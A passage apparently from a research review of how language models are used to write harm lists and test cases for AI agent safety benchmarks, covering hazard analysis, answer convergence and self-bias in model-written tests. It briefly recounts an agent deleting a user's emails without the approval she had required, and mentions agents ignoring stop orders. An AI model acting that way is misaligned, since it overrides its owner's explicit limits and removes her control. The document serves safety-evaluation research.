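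Deepfakes appear under both societal impacts and AI-generated content, so a zero for AI-generated content doesn't show that GPT-4 never mentioned them. The governance category includes the need for regulation, which is an odd answer to a request for "a single negative impact of this technology". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a later news-based typology, has a governance category with a similar share, 6.13% of impacts, but defines it in nearly the opposite way, as harm that results from governance policies and regulations.

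The study is good evidence that GPT-4's first answers clustered around jobs and privacy, but much weaker evidence about what a longer list would have left out. It also concerns AI's effects on society, which are very different from an agent's tool calls.

### Hazard lists in engineering

Hazard analysis is closer to agent testing because engineers list the ways a particular system's actions could cause harm. They also publish their lists, so researchers can compare a model's list with one that people wrote.

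Many of the experiments use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. The analyst first defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams the system's controllers, the commands they give (called control actions) and the feedback they receive. The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what might cause that.

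A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't give it when it should
- the controller gives it when it shouldn't
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

A system with only 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to harm, so engineers would understandably like some help.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested an early version of ChatGPT on three designs for a water heater. They asked 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could let the outgoing water exceed 90°C. Since the researchers supplied each possible hazard, they were testing whether ChatGPT could recognize hazards. Fifty of the answers (64%) met the fairly low bar of containing something correct and useful. The proportion fell from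 five out of six for the simplest heater to 25 out of 44 for the most complex, and the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. ChatGPT got the valve question right but wrongly added that the inflow doesn't affect the temperature of the outgoing water, when cold water flowing in would cool the tank.

In early trials, ChatGPT kept suggesting additional dangerous events, such as the tank freezing, so the researchers told it that there were no others.

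In the same year, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's lists with published human analyses of a car's emergency-braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some unsafe actions that the experts hadn't, but missed some that they had. When taken through the method one step at a time, it found all the unsafe actions the experts had listed and more. The results were best when people analysed each answer before asking the next question, though those results were partly the people's work.

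Whether the model left these items out therefore depended on how it was asked. Qi and colleagues also found that a narrower prompt can make omissions worse. For the electricity system, a template written specifically for STPA correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per command than a general-purpose prompt, although a larger share of its output was correct. The drop only just reached statistical significance, but the trade-off is plausible because a model that sticks to answers likely to be correct will make fewer mistakes and leave more out.

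Later studies often measure only the mistakes in a model's list. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and annotators judged 39 of them (78%) correct and useful. An engineer can use that rate to estimate how many entries to delete, but not how many harms are missing, because all 39 could be about the same few commands.

Models still omit hazards, however. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the use of language models in safety engineering. In the studies that relied mainly on prompting, recurring problems included missed rare hazards and generic or duplicate entries. They don't report how common these problems were, but they point out that the knowledge needed to foresee a hazard is often in a company's private files, which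 is another reason to expect them. Similarly, a model can't predict that the assistant will confuse two people called John if it hasn't been told that the owner knows both.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on industrial hazard analyses for cars, reports that models often named the main malfunction but left out the circumstances, such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface, poor visibility or nearby traffic. These details affect whether a driver could avoid the crash.

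The same thing could easily happen with agents. "Deletes emails without approval" is an obvious entry for a list of harms, but it leaves out the size of the inbox, and a test based on it might use only twenty messages. Summer Yue's agent behaved well in a small inbox and went wrong only in her much larger real one.

### Do stronger models leave out less?

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report what looks like clear evidence that better models have fewer blind spots. They built Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool in which language models carry out an STPA, and had it analyse its own design. They then scored the results against 29 principles. Twenty-one concern the analysis the tool writes, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concern the software around the model, such as logging every call to it.

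Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the other set, the software principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability, rather than the wording of the principles, limits how many of the software principles they recover.

The prompt for both pairs contained all 29 principles, so "recovering" a principle may mean little more than repeating it in the right place. The researchers did check for simple copying. They gave the same prompt to models analysing a car's emergency-braking system, and text matching the eight software principles almost never appeared. This rules out the crudest kind of repetition, but a braking system makes no calls to a language model, so there would be nothing to log. They also repeated the experiment with a second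 tool, whose description didn't mention logs. The stronger pair again recovered all eight principles, but the principles were still in the prompt.

The weaker pair recovered six of the eight with no principles in the prompt and three with the full set. Over three repeats the averages were 4.7 and 3.0, so the gap is partly noise, but those models can clearly recover more than three.

The scoring also favours models that write more, because a program searched each analysis for keywords. When the models analysed the tool separately, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 248 unsafe control actions and GPT-4o wrote 48. The weaker pair reached eight out of eight when it had a longer description of the same tool. When GPT-4o replaced the keyword search as judge, the weaker pair's score of six fell to two and its score of three fell to zero.

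Stronger models probably write broader hazard lists, as the difference on the 21 principles suggests. But the result is too circular to show much about what either pair would list without help. The study also lacked a list from outside experts, as Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge, so no model could be marked down for omitting a hazard that the researchers had missed too. A cleaner experiment would have engineers write the target list separately and keep it out of every prompt.

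### Making the model answer every question

The tool's structure is more useful to benchmark builders than its score. The models write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The models have to fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why none applies, so they can't omit a type by accident.

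If each of the email-and-payment assistant's eight tools counts as a command, the code would create 32 slots. The four for "schedule a transfer" might look like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The assistant forgets to schedule the rent |
| Done when it shouldn't be | It schedules a payment for a fraudulent invoice |
| Wrong time or order | It schedules a bill for the day before the money arrives |
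| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The cleaner's payments continue after she has left |

The question in the last slot, "could this go on too long?", points almost directly to the runaway payment, so the model no longer has to come up with that harm unprompted. This brings the task closer to recognition, which is useful if a model can recognise many harms that it rarely lists.

A slot ensures that the model is asked a question, but not that it gives a good answer. The model can fill all four slots with versions of the same fraudulent invoice, or write "not applicable" too readily. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V3 returned incomplete text for eight slots, and the software recorded them as not applicable. The software logged the problem, but someone would have to read the log to notice it.

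The slots also depend on the controllers and commands that the model listed earlier. An agent's list of tools is known exactly, but its owner is also a controller and is easy to forget. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval was in effect a command that stopped too soon. An analysis would have had a slot for that only if it included her among the controllers, rather than covering only the agent's tools.

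### People leave harms out too

A fair test compares a model's list with what people write, not with a perfect list. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied how people describe the risks of AI by searching about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face. They found 64,116 cards with a section on risks, but nearly 53,000 of these still contained the default template that asks the developer to fill in the risks.

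The researchers compared the rest with the MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with harms in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms, but only 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. Misinformation made up 13% of the recorded harms, 10% of the developers' risks and 6% of the researchers'. Rao and colleagues call these blind spots and suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what other people decide to do with a model.

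The figures need careful interpretation. GPT-4o did much of the sorting, and when the researchers tested it on risks that people had already classified, many of its errors involved malicious use and misinformation. The incident database relies on news reports, which tend to miss slow harms such as growing inequality. Developers as a group hadn't forgotten malicious use, since 4% of their 37,401 mentions is about 1,500, but they wrote about it much less often than it appeared in the news. The same caution applies to GPT-4's 0.77% for governance.

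Still, the study makes it hard to argue that builders should go back to writing their taxonomies entirely by hand. It is more useful to ask whether people and models leave out the same harms. Suppose an assistant could cause ten harms, of which people would list six and a model would list five. If their omissions are independent, the two lists together should cover about eight, but if the model's five are all among the people's six, the model adds nothing.

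*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes an optimistic view, arguing that people in laboratories miss hazards mainly because they are tired, busy or used to them, and that a model's errors are largely unrelated to these lapses as long as people don't defer to it. For example, someone absorbed in an experiment might forget about static electricity, but a verbose model will probably mention it. Similarly, when Allaham and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 and their fine-tuned Mistral-7B about the possible harms of their own research, both models suggested some that the researchers hadn't considered, including that people might trust public decisions less if AI had influenced them.

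Using a model to list harms works well for harms that people know about but forget. It's less convincing for harms that nobody has written about yet, since models learn from what people write. The compaction problem in Summer Yue's inbox may well have been unfamiliar to both people and models.

### What review can and can't repair

The third premise was that reviewers don't add the missing harms. The clearest measurements come from *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which used language models as reviewers of word lists. The researchers started with 240 lists of words that correctly answered a question based on a definition and an example. In one version of each list they added two plausible wrong words, and in another they removed two correct ones. They asked three models of different sizes to correct the lists.

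| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Additions suggested per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

All three models were much better at removing words than at restoring them. The largest model restored the most, but it also suggested an average of more than five extra words for lists that had nothing missing, so guessing may explain much of its better score.

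*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name, so confirming that a list is complete means producing the list again. A reviewer can delete a bad entry about a payment error after reading it, but to notice that the runaway payment is missing, it has to think of that harm itself, which the first model failed to do. A second model may well fail in the same way.

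These models were fairly old and worked on word lists, so the percentages won't apply to lists of harms, and they don't measure human reviewers. But the explanation doesn't depend on the reviewer being a model, and a list of harms is probably harder to complete than a list of words because nobody knows all the harms.

People who work from a model's draft may also overlook hazards, a problem that *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) names in its title. The draft suggests what sort of thing counts as a hazard, and checking its entries takes time that could have gone into looking for others. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the model didn't mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job.

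Siddique turns this into a formula. Let m be the share of hazards that the model finds, h the share that a person would find working alone, and a the fraction of the person's ability that remains after these four effects. The expected share for a model's draft with one human reviewer is

Q = m + (1 − m) × a × h

With m = 0.65, h = 0.85 and a = 0.10, the result is 68%, well below the 85% the person would have found alone. If the person makes a list first and then asks the model what is missing, a related formula gives about 90%.

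Siddique makes clear that these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering, and the value of *a* comes from multiplying four guesses. With the same *m* and *h*, the reviewer would have to keep about two thirds of their normal ability for the draft to do any good, and we don't know whether real reviewers do. The formula also assumes that people and models miss hazards independently. But the practical advice doesn't need exact figures, because having people write their own list before they see the model's takes little effort.

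Reviewers may not even delete the bad entries. In the wheel-brake study, Raeisdanaei and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios that could lead to harm. The prompt included some hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the scenarios were linked to such hazards. One was about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful. Each scenario makes sense by itself, and the reviewers seem to have judged them individually.

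Review can fix the faulty cases in an agent benchmark, as it did for Agent-SafetyBench. Finding a harm the model left off its list, like the runaway payment, would take different work. That could mean going through the tools one slot at a time, reading incident reports, or asking a few business owners what has gone wrong with their standing orders.

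## Whether model-written lists settle on the same familiar harms

A list can include the runaway payment and still be a poor basis for a benchmark. Suppose a model proposes a hundred harms for the email-and-payment assistant, including fifty phishing emails, twenty-five fraudulent invoices, and the cleaner's payments that never stop. If the builder turns every entry into a test case, seventy-five tests will be about scams and only one will be about the runaway payment.

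Convergence, where a list mostly repeats the same familiar harms, is a different fault from a blind spot, where a list leaves a harm out. A list made up mostly of runaway payments has converged, but it has no blind spot for them. Another model might spread a hundred entries evenly over nine other kinds of harm. Its list would look far more varied, but it would have a blind spot for runaway payments.

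Lists can resemble each other for three reasons: one model may repeat itself across runs, different models may give the same answers, and people may copy headings from one benchmark into the next. Showing a model its earlier answers can reduce repetition, and adding another model helps if the two tend to answer differently. Neither remedy affects headings that a researcher took from an earlier paper.

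### How bunched is a list?

A simple count of categories can't detect bunching, because a category with one entry counts as much as a category with fifty. The effective number of categories takes the shares into account. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of items is spread:

N = exp(H), where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_k ln p_k)

Here p₁ is the share of entries in the first category, p₂ the share in the second, and so on up to the last category, k. N is 1 if all the entries are in one category and 10 if they are split equally among ten.

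The table shows two invented lists of a hundred harms for the assistant.

| Kind of harm | Bunched list | Spread-out list |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 14 |
| Fraudulent invoices | 25 | 13 |
| Leaked customer data | 15 | 12 |
| Deleted emails | 4 | 11 |
| Payments to the wrong person | 1 | 10 |
| Payments of the wrong amount | 1 | 10 |
| Bills paid twice | 1 | 9 |
| Runaway scheduled payments | 1 | 8 |
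| Bills paid late | 1 | 7 |
| Misleading messages to customers | 1 | 6 |
| **Effective number of categories** | **4.0** | **9.7** |

In the bunched list, phishing contributes −0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.35 to the entropy, and each category with a single entry contributes −0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.05. The ten contributions add up to 1.38, and e to the power of 1.38 is about 4.0, so the ten-category list is about as varied as a list with four categories of equal size.

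Both lists cover all ten kinds of harm, but they would give very different test results. With one test per entry, an agent that behaves safely in the first three categories and unsafely in the other seven would score 90% on the bunched list and 39% on the spread-out one.

The effective number depends on how someone sorts the entries into categories. Phishing emails and fraudulent invoices are both scams that arrive by email, and merging them lowers the bunched list's effective number from 4.0 to 2.5. Two lists are comparable only if the same person or program has sorted both into the same categories. A list with a high effective number can still omit a harm, since one spread evenly over the nine categories other than runaway payments would score 9.

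### One model, thirty test cases

The most direct evidence that models repeat themselves when writing agent harms comes from an appendix to SIRAJ. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 write 30 test cases for a given agent and risk category, without showing it the cases it had already written. On average, the 30 cases contained only 6.68 different risk outcomes. If the outcomes had been drawn at random from fifteen equally likely ones, we would expect about thirteen different outcomes.

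The same sets of 30 cases contained an average of 15.6 different sequences of tool calls. So the cases varied more in how the agent would cause the harm than in what the harm was.

GPT-5 named a wider range of harms when Zhou and colleagues asked for the outcomes as a list, up to fifteen at a time. The number of different outcomes kept growing and easily passed 6.68. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from asking GPT-5 the same question repeatedly without showing it its earlier answers. The prompt for the 30 cases also included seven example cases, which could have made the answers more alike. GPT-4o's narrow first attempt at writing cases for Agent-SafetyBench also started from an example.

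This is good evidence that one model repeats harms when prompted in one way. The best evidence on agreement between different models comes from tasks unrelated to harm.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when a question has many good answers. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 50 times per request, using settings that allow a fair amount of randomness.

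The comparison used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two texts is close to 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if their lists match. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

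In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. They described two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this evidence and objects mainly to comparing the similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which have a median of about 0.11. That baseline makes 0.8 look extraordinary, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

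Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. The 20% figure comes from having Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by idea, and the 32% figure from a clustering program. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

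Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Less common images included 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers contained several metaphors.

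This looks a lot like the bunched list of harms, in that one answer dominates but unusual ones exist. The amount of variety depends on which answers are counted. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across everything the models wrote, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. Many of the less common metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several at once.

Time was also a convenient example for the original argument because it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

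They then tried five alternative prompts to see whether different wording would make the answers more diverse. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and do something else. All five raised the measured diversity of the answers. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

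The rewording seems to have made the most common answer less frequent without clearly adding alternatives. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the share of answers that Claude Fable 5 couldn't classify roughly doubled.

### Are people more varied?

Neither study had a human baseline, so it's hard to interpret how often the models compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

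Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, got around this by using an existing collection of answers that volunteers had written to chatbot prompts. They gave 390 of the prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 openly available models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

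Switching models closes a little over half the gap in similarity between rerunning one model and asking different people. That fraction may not apply to the number of ideas, because equal changes in similarity don't necessarily mean equal changes in that number.

The same-model result is solid, since it held in all 13 languages, with two other embedding models, and with a simpler measure that counts shared runs of four characters. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting every answer to 500 characters made little difference. The comparison between different models and different people is less secure. It uses only one embedding model and about three human answers per prompt, and in Basque the people's answers were more alike than the models'. Chatbots also share a style, so two models with different ideas could still sound more alike than two people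 do.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name an example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and vegetables, up to eight times each. Parikh allowed only one-word answers, which avoids the problem of style, and counted exact matches. *Oak* made up 95% of the tree answers and *hammer* 95% of the tool answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

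Two details are especially relevant to lists of harms. When models didn't give the top answer, they mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. The top answer was also the word used most often in writing, among those the models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. *Potato* appears in writing more often than *carrot*, but only four of 828 vegetable answers were potatoes.

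That complicates the explanation that phishing tops a model's list because people have written so much about it. The amount of writing probably affects which harms a model can list, but something else seems to determine which comes first. The open models whose training stages Parikh could compare moved most towards the shared answers during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example replies.

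### What carries over to lists of harms

The percentages for naming a tree don't transfer to listing harms for an email assistant, because the tasks differ in ways that could make harm lists more varied or less. A proposed harm has to be possible with the agent's tools, whereas any tree is a valid answer. Builders also give the model far more information than "name a tree", and some of them show it what it has already written.

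One-word answers are an extreme case. A model that always says *oak* when asked to name a tree might still produce a good list of twenty trees. Benchmark builders who ask for one harm at a time, in separate runs, are closer to Parikh's experiment than those who ask for fifteen at once, and Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that asking for them all at once works better.

The runner-up effect, in which banning a model's most common answer leads it to overuse the next one, may well carry over to lists of harms. Chen and colleagues state that prompting tends to bring out "obvious and well-anticipated failure patterns", though they don't measure this directly. Their instructions for writing test cases ban prize and lottery scams and suggest a locked account or an overdue invoice instead. This should remove one cliché, but the suggested replacements could become overused too. A builder who bans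 the most common category should count the categories again to see what replaced it.

"The assistant emails the contract to the wrong John" and "the assistant pays the wrong John" are different harms, but they share most of their words and would probably get a high similarity score. A builder who deletes near-duplicates above a threshold of 0.8, without checking that threshold against pairs of harms that people consider different, could delete some real harms too. Similarity scores can also make a bad list look varied. In Davey and colleagues' data, some very small models looked unusually varied in certain languages because their answers were incoherent, and a list of impossible harms would look varied for the same reason.

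*HarmProfile* (2026) is closer in subject and more encouraging. It scores harmful content written by frontier models for severity and diversity, and most of the models drew on a broad range of scenarios instead of a few templates. Models with more harmful output also tended to have more varied output, and both increased with capability. The models differed in which categories of harm they were worst at. But a model that writes many kinds of harmful text won't necessarily foresee many kinds of accident with a payment tool. Davey and colleagues found nearly the opposite relationship in ordinary conversation, where models gave less varied answers in the languages they handled best, so it would be unwise to assume that the next generation of models will solve the problem or make it worse.

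The most direct experiment would be easy to run. Ten models would receive the same description of the assistant, and each would list a hundred harms. Human raters would sort all thousand under one set of headings without knowing which model wrote which harm. They would then do the same with lists from people who worked separately, which would provide a human baseline. This would measure repetition and agreement on the actual task of listing harms for an assistant.

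### Headings that pass from one benchmark to the next

Two benchmarks can also look alike because one borrowed from the other. Agent-SafetyBench is a good place to see this happen.

Zhang and colleagues drew on two agent studies, R-Judge and Haicosystem, for their risk categories. R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot risks in records of agents' behaviour, also supplied some of the test cases. Others came from AgentDojo, GuardAgent, ToolEmu, ToolSword and InjecAgent.

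Zhou and colleagues then adapted seven of the eight categories for SIRAJ, keeping their names, and dropped the one that involves no tools. Chen and colleagues compared SafeAudit, their system for finding gaps in benchmarks, with SIRAJ. One of the three benchmarks they audited was Agent-SafetyBench, and their main judge was the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for it. In that part of the study, the environments, the judge and one of the competing methods all derive from the same project. Chen and colleagues also used two other benchmarks and checked some results with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so their findings don't depend on that project alone.

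Reusing categories is legitimate, saves work and makes results easier to compare. But many papers list "lead to property loss" because researchers chose that heading once and others kept it, so the agreement between papers isn't evidence that language models tend to name the same harms.

SIRAJ also inherits omissions from Agent-SafetyBench. Neither has a heading for agents that resist human control or for harms that arise when several agents interact. Li and colleagues give each of these its own category in their survey of 40 benchmarks. A test about an agent that ignores an order to stop could still fit under "property loss" if the agent was deleting files at the time, but the inherited headings wouldn't prompt anyone to write it.

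Copying and a model's habits can also jointly shape a benchmark. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites, phones and robots. People chose its nine risk categories, following earlier taxonomies, but GPT-5 selects the category that best fits each website and phone task and rewrites the task to include that risk. GPT-5's selections therefore determine how many tests most categories get. If it strongly favors privacy risks, the tests will cluster in that category even though the list of categories is sensible.

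Model-written lists may also converge through a slower process, as benchmark papers enter the models' training text. A model that lists "property loss" and "compromised availability" from memory may be repeating Agent-SafetyBench. If so, its list isn't independent support for those categories. Comparing models trained before and after the benchmark appeared in December 2024 would give some idea of how often this happens.

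The field as a whole is less uniform than this one family of papers. According to the survey of 40 benchmarks, most groups worked largely independently, with overlapping but incomplete lists of risks. The survey also tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). This suggests that copied headings haven't made all agent-safety tests interchangeable, but it doesn't tell us how much the benchmarks' harms overlap, because the four cover three different kinds of risk and use different methods.

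But the survey also found that benchmarks disproportionately test dangers from outside the agent, such as attackers and malicious instructions, over faults that arise within it. People usually choose the top-level headings, so models are unlikely to be the only reason phishing emails appear so often.

### Perhaps phishing really does matter most

Models may agree on a harm because it is a serious one. If ten accountants who have never met all warn a business owner about fraudulent invoices, the owner should probably take the risk seriously. Ten models that put phishing first may likewise be right, and a benchmark shouldn't give phishing and late bills equal weight.

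Models also agree on questions that have no correct answer. Asked to name a tree, they answered *oak* 95% of the time. If models would converge on a particular harm whether or not it mattered most, their agreement is weak evidence that it does. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from independent sources, such as accountants who learned about the same kind of invoices from different clients.

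How often people mention a harm isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. In Rao and colleagues' catalogue of risks from model cards, overreliance on AI and socioeconomic harms each made up less than 2% of the entries. These harms may be unimportant, or developers may rarely think about them when they fill in a model card. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the same developers also rarely mentioned malicious use.

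Records of what goes wrong would help show whether a model lists a harm often because it is important or because it is familiar. For the email-and-payment assistant, these might be disputed payments, refund requests and support tickets. Giving phishing half of the list would be about right if phishing caused about half of the money lost, but not if most of the losses came from duplicate bills and forgotten standing orders. Someone would have to decide whether to count incidents or add up the damage, because a rare mistake that empties the account may matter more than a hundred late bills.

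An easier test, which anyone with access to a model could run in an afternoon, is to change the description of the assistant and see whether the list changes. If the assistant can read email only from its owner's staff, a model that ranks harms by importance should drop most ordinary phishing from its list. If scheduled payments have no end date or spending limit, it should move runaway payments up. If phishing stays on top despite these changes, habit is a better explanation for its rank than importance. The test wouldn't prove that the weights on the original list were right, but it would show whether they respond to the facts.

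Builders can write a similar number of test cases for each kind of harm and weight the results later, when they know more about which harms matter. If they write fifty cases about phishing and only one about a runaway payment, they won't learn much about how the agent handles runaway payments, however they weight the results.

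## Whether models score better on tests they wrote

Suppose a model writes a hundred tests for the email-and-payment assistant, then acts as the assistant in them and behaves safely in 90. It might have scored differently on tests that someone else wrote. It might have done better on its own tests because it knew the subjects, the phrasing or the intended answers, or worse because it happened to write tests that were unusually hard for it.

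Most of the measurements come from mathematics, multiple-choice questions and translation, where it's easier to agree on what a good answer is. They show that models have a clear advantage on tests they wrote in some conditions and almost none in others.

### Measuring the advantage

A high score on a model's own test proves little, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, deal with this by having a group of reference models take the same test. A model's relative score is its accuracy divided by the group's average accuracy:

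r(M | T) = R(M | T) ÷ [(R(M₁ | T) + … + R(M_K | T)) / K]

Here R(M | T) is the accuracy of model M on test T, and M₁ to M_K are the reference models. Self-bias is the difference between two relative scores:

B(M) = r(M | test written by M) − r(M | test written by people)

For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, has a relative score of 1.10. If it scores 50% on a human-written test where the group also averages 50%, its relative score is 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. A positive value means the model did better, relative to the group, on its own test.

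Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests and take each other's. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 is about six percentage points. Newer models make fewer mistakes in these subjects, so the size of the bias may have changed.

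Some of the seven models had probably seen the human-written questions during training. A statistical check suggested this for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such exposure makes those models' self-bias look too small and the others' too large, but the errors cancel out in the average because the seven models were also the reference group, and relative scores within a group always average 1. The average self-bias is therefore the average relative score on a model's own test, minus 1. Benchmark builders can estimate a group's average self-bias without a human-written test if every model takes all the models' tests.

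### Mostly wrong answer keys

To find out where the advantage came from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time.

| Source of bias | What the model took | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People's questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
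| Style | People's questions in the model's wording, with people's answer key | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three values. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the whole effect of 0.103, so the three must overlap somewhat. Their order is more reliable than their exact shares.

Wrong labels help the model that wrote them because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gets a sum wrong in the answer key and makes the same error when it takes the test, it gets the mark, and a model that does the sum correctly loses a mark.

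Yuan and colleagues also prove that this has to happen on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. If the model writes the key and then answers separately, the two agree with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the possible answers. Averaged over T models, this exceeds the agreement with a key from a randomly chosen model in the group by

(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

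Models' average score can't be lower with their own answer keys than with keys drawn at random from the group, because the difference is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Suppose one model answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" otherwise, while another answers "12" 30% of the time and "15" otherwise. Whichever answer is correct, they score 82% and 58% with their own keys, an average of 70%. With keys drawn at random from the two models, they average 52%.

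In an agent test, the equivalent is a mistaken expected answer. A model writing the test might decide that when the owner has two contacts called John, the safe action is to pay whichever one emailed last. If the same model is then tested as the assistant, it would pay that John and pass, while a model that asks the owner which John to pay would fail.

Question domain is the part closest to choosing harm categories, and it contributed little to self-bias, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers had already fixed the subtasks, such as algebra, and the models chose topics only within them. The result is therefore relevant to models choosing specific outcomes within a given harm category, and much less so to models choosing the categories themselves. Self-bias is also a relative measure, so it can't detect the omission of a harm if that omission raises every model's score by the same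 proportion.

### Pooling several writers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy combines repairs to individual questions with a pool of generators. The generators share their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and look at each other's answers before settling the key. The researchers then draw questions from all the generators, taking more from those whose results agree with the pool's. In mathematics, the steps had these effects:

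| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With the three repairs | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With the repairs and an equal pool | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With the repairs and a weighted pool | 0.014 | 0.94 |

The correlation measures how closely models' scores on the generated test follow their scores on the human-written one. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

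Pooling questions from several generators accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. In an equal pool of three generators, each model has written a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, and the measured value was 0.031. With seven generators it was 0.008, somewhat lower than the 0.014 expected from dilution.

Giving a generator less weight when its results disagree with the others' is riskier for a safety test. The generator might disagree because it tested a harm that the others all overlooked. Weighting the generators equally avoids this risk and keeps most of the benefit. However, pooling cannot remove a bias that all the generators share, which is a concern because models give such similar answers to open questions.

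### When the author is also the judge

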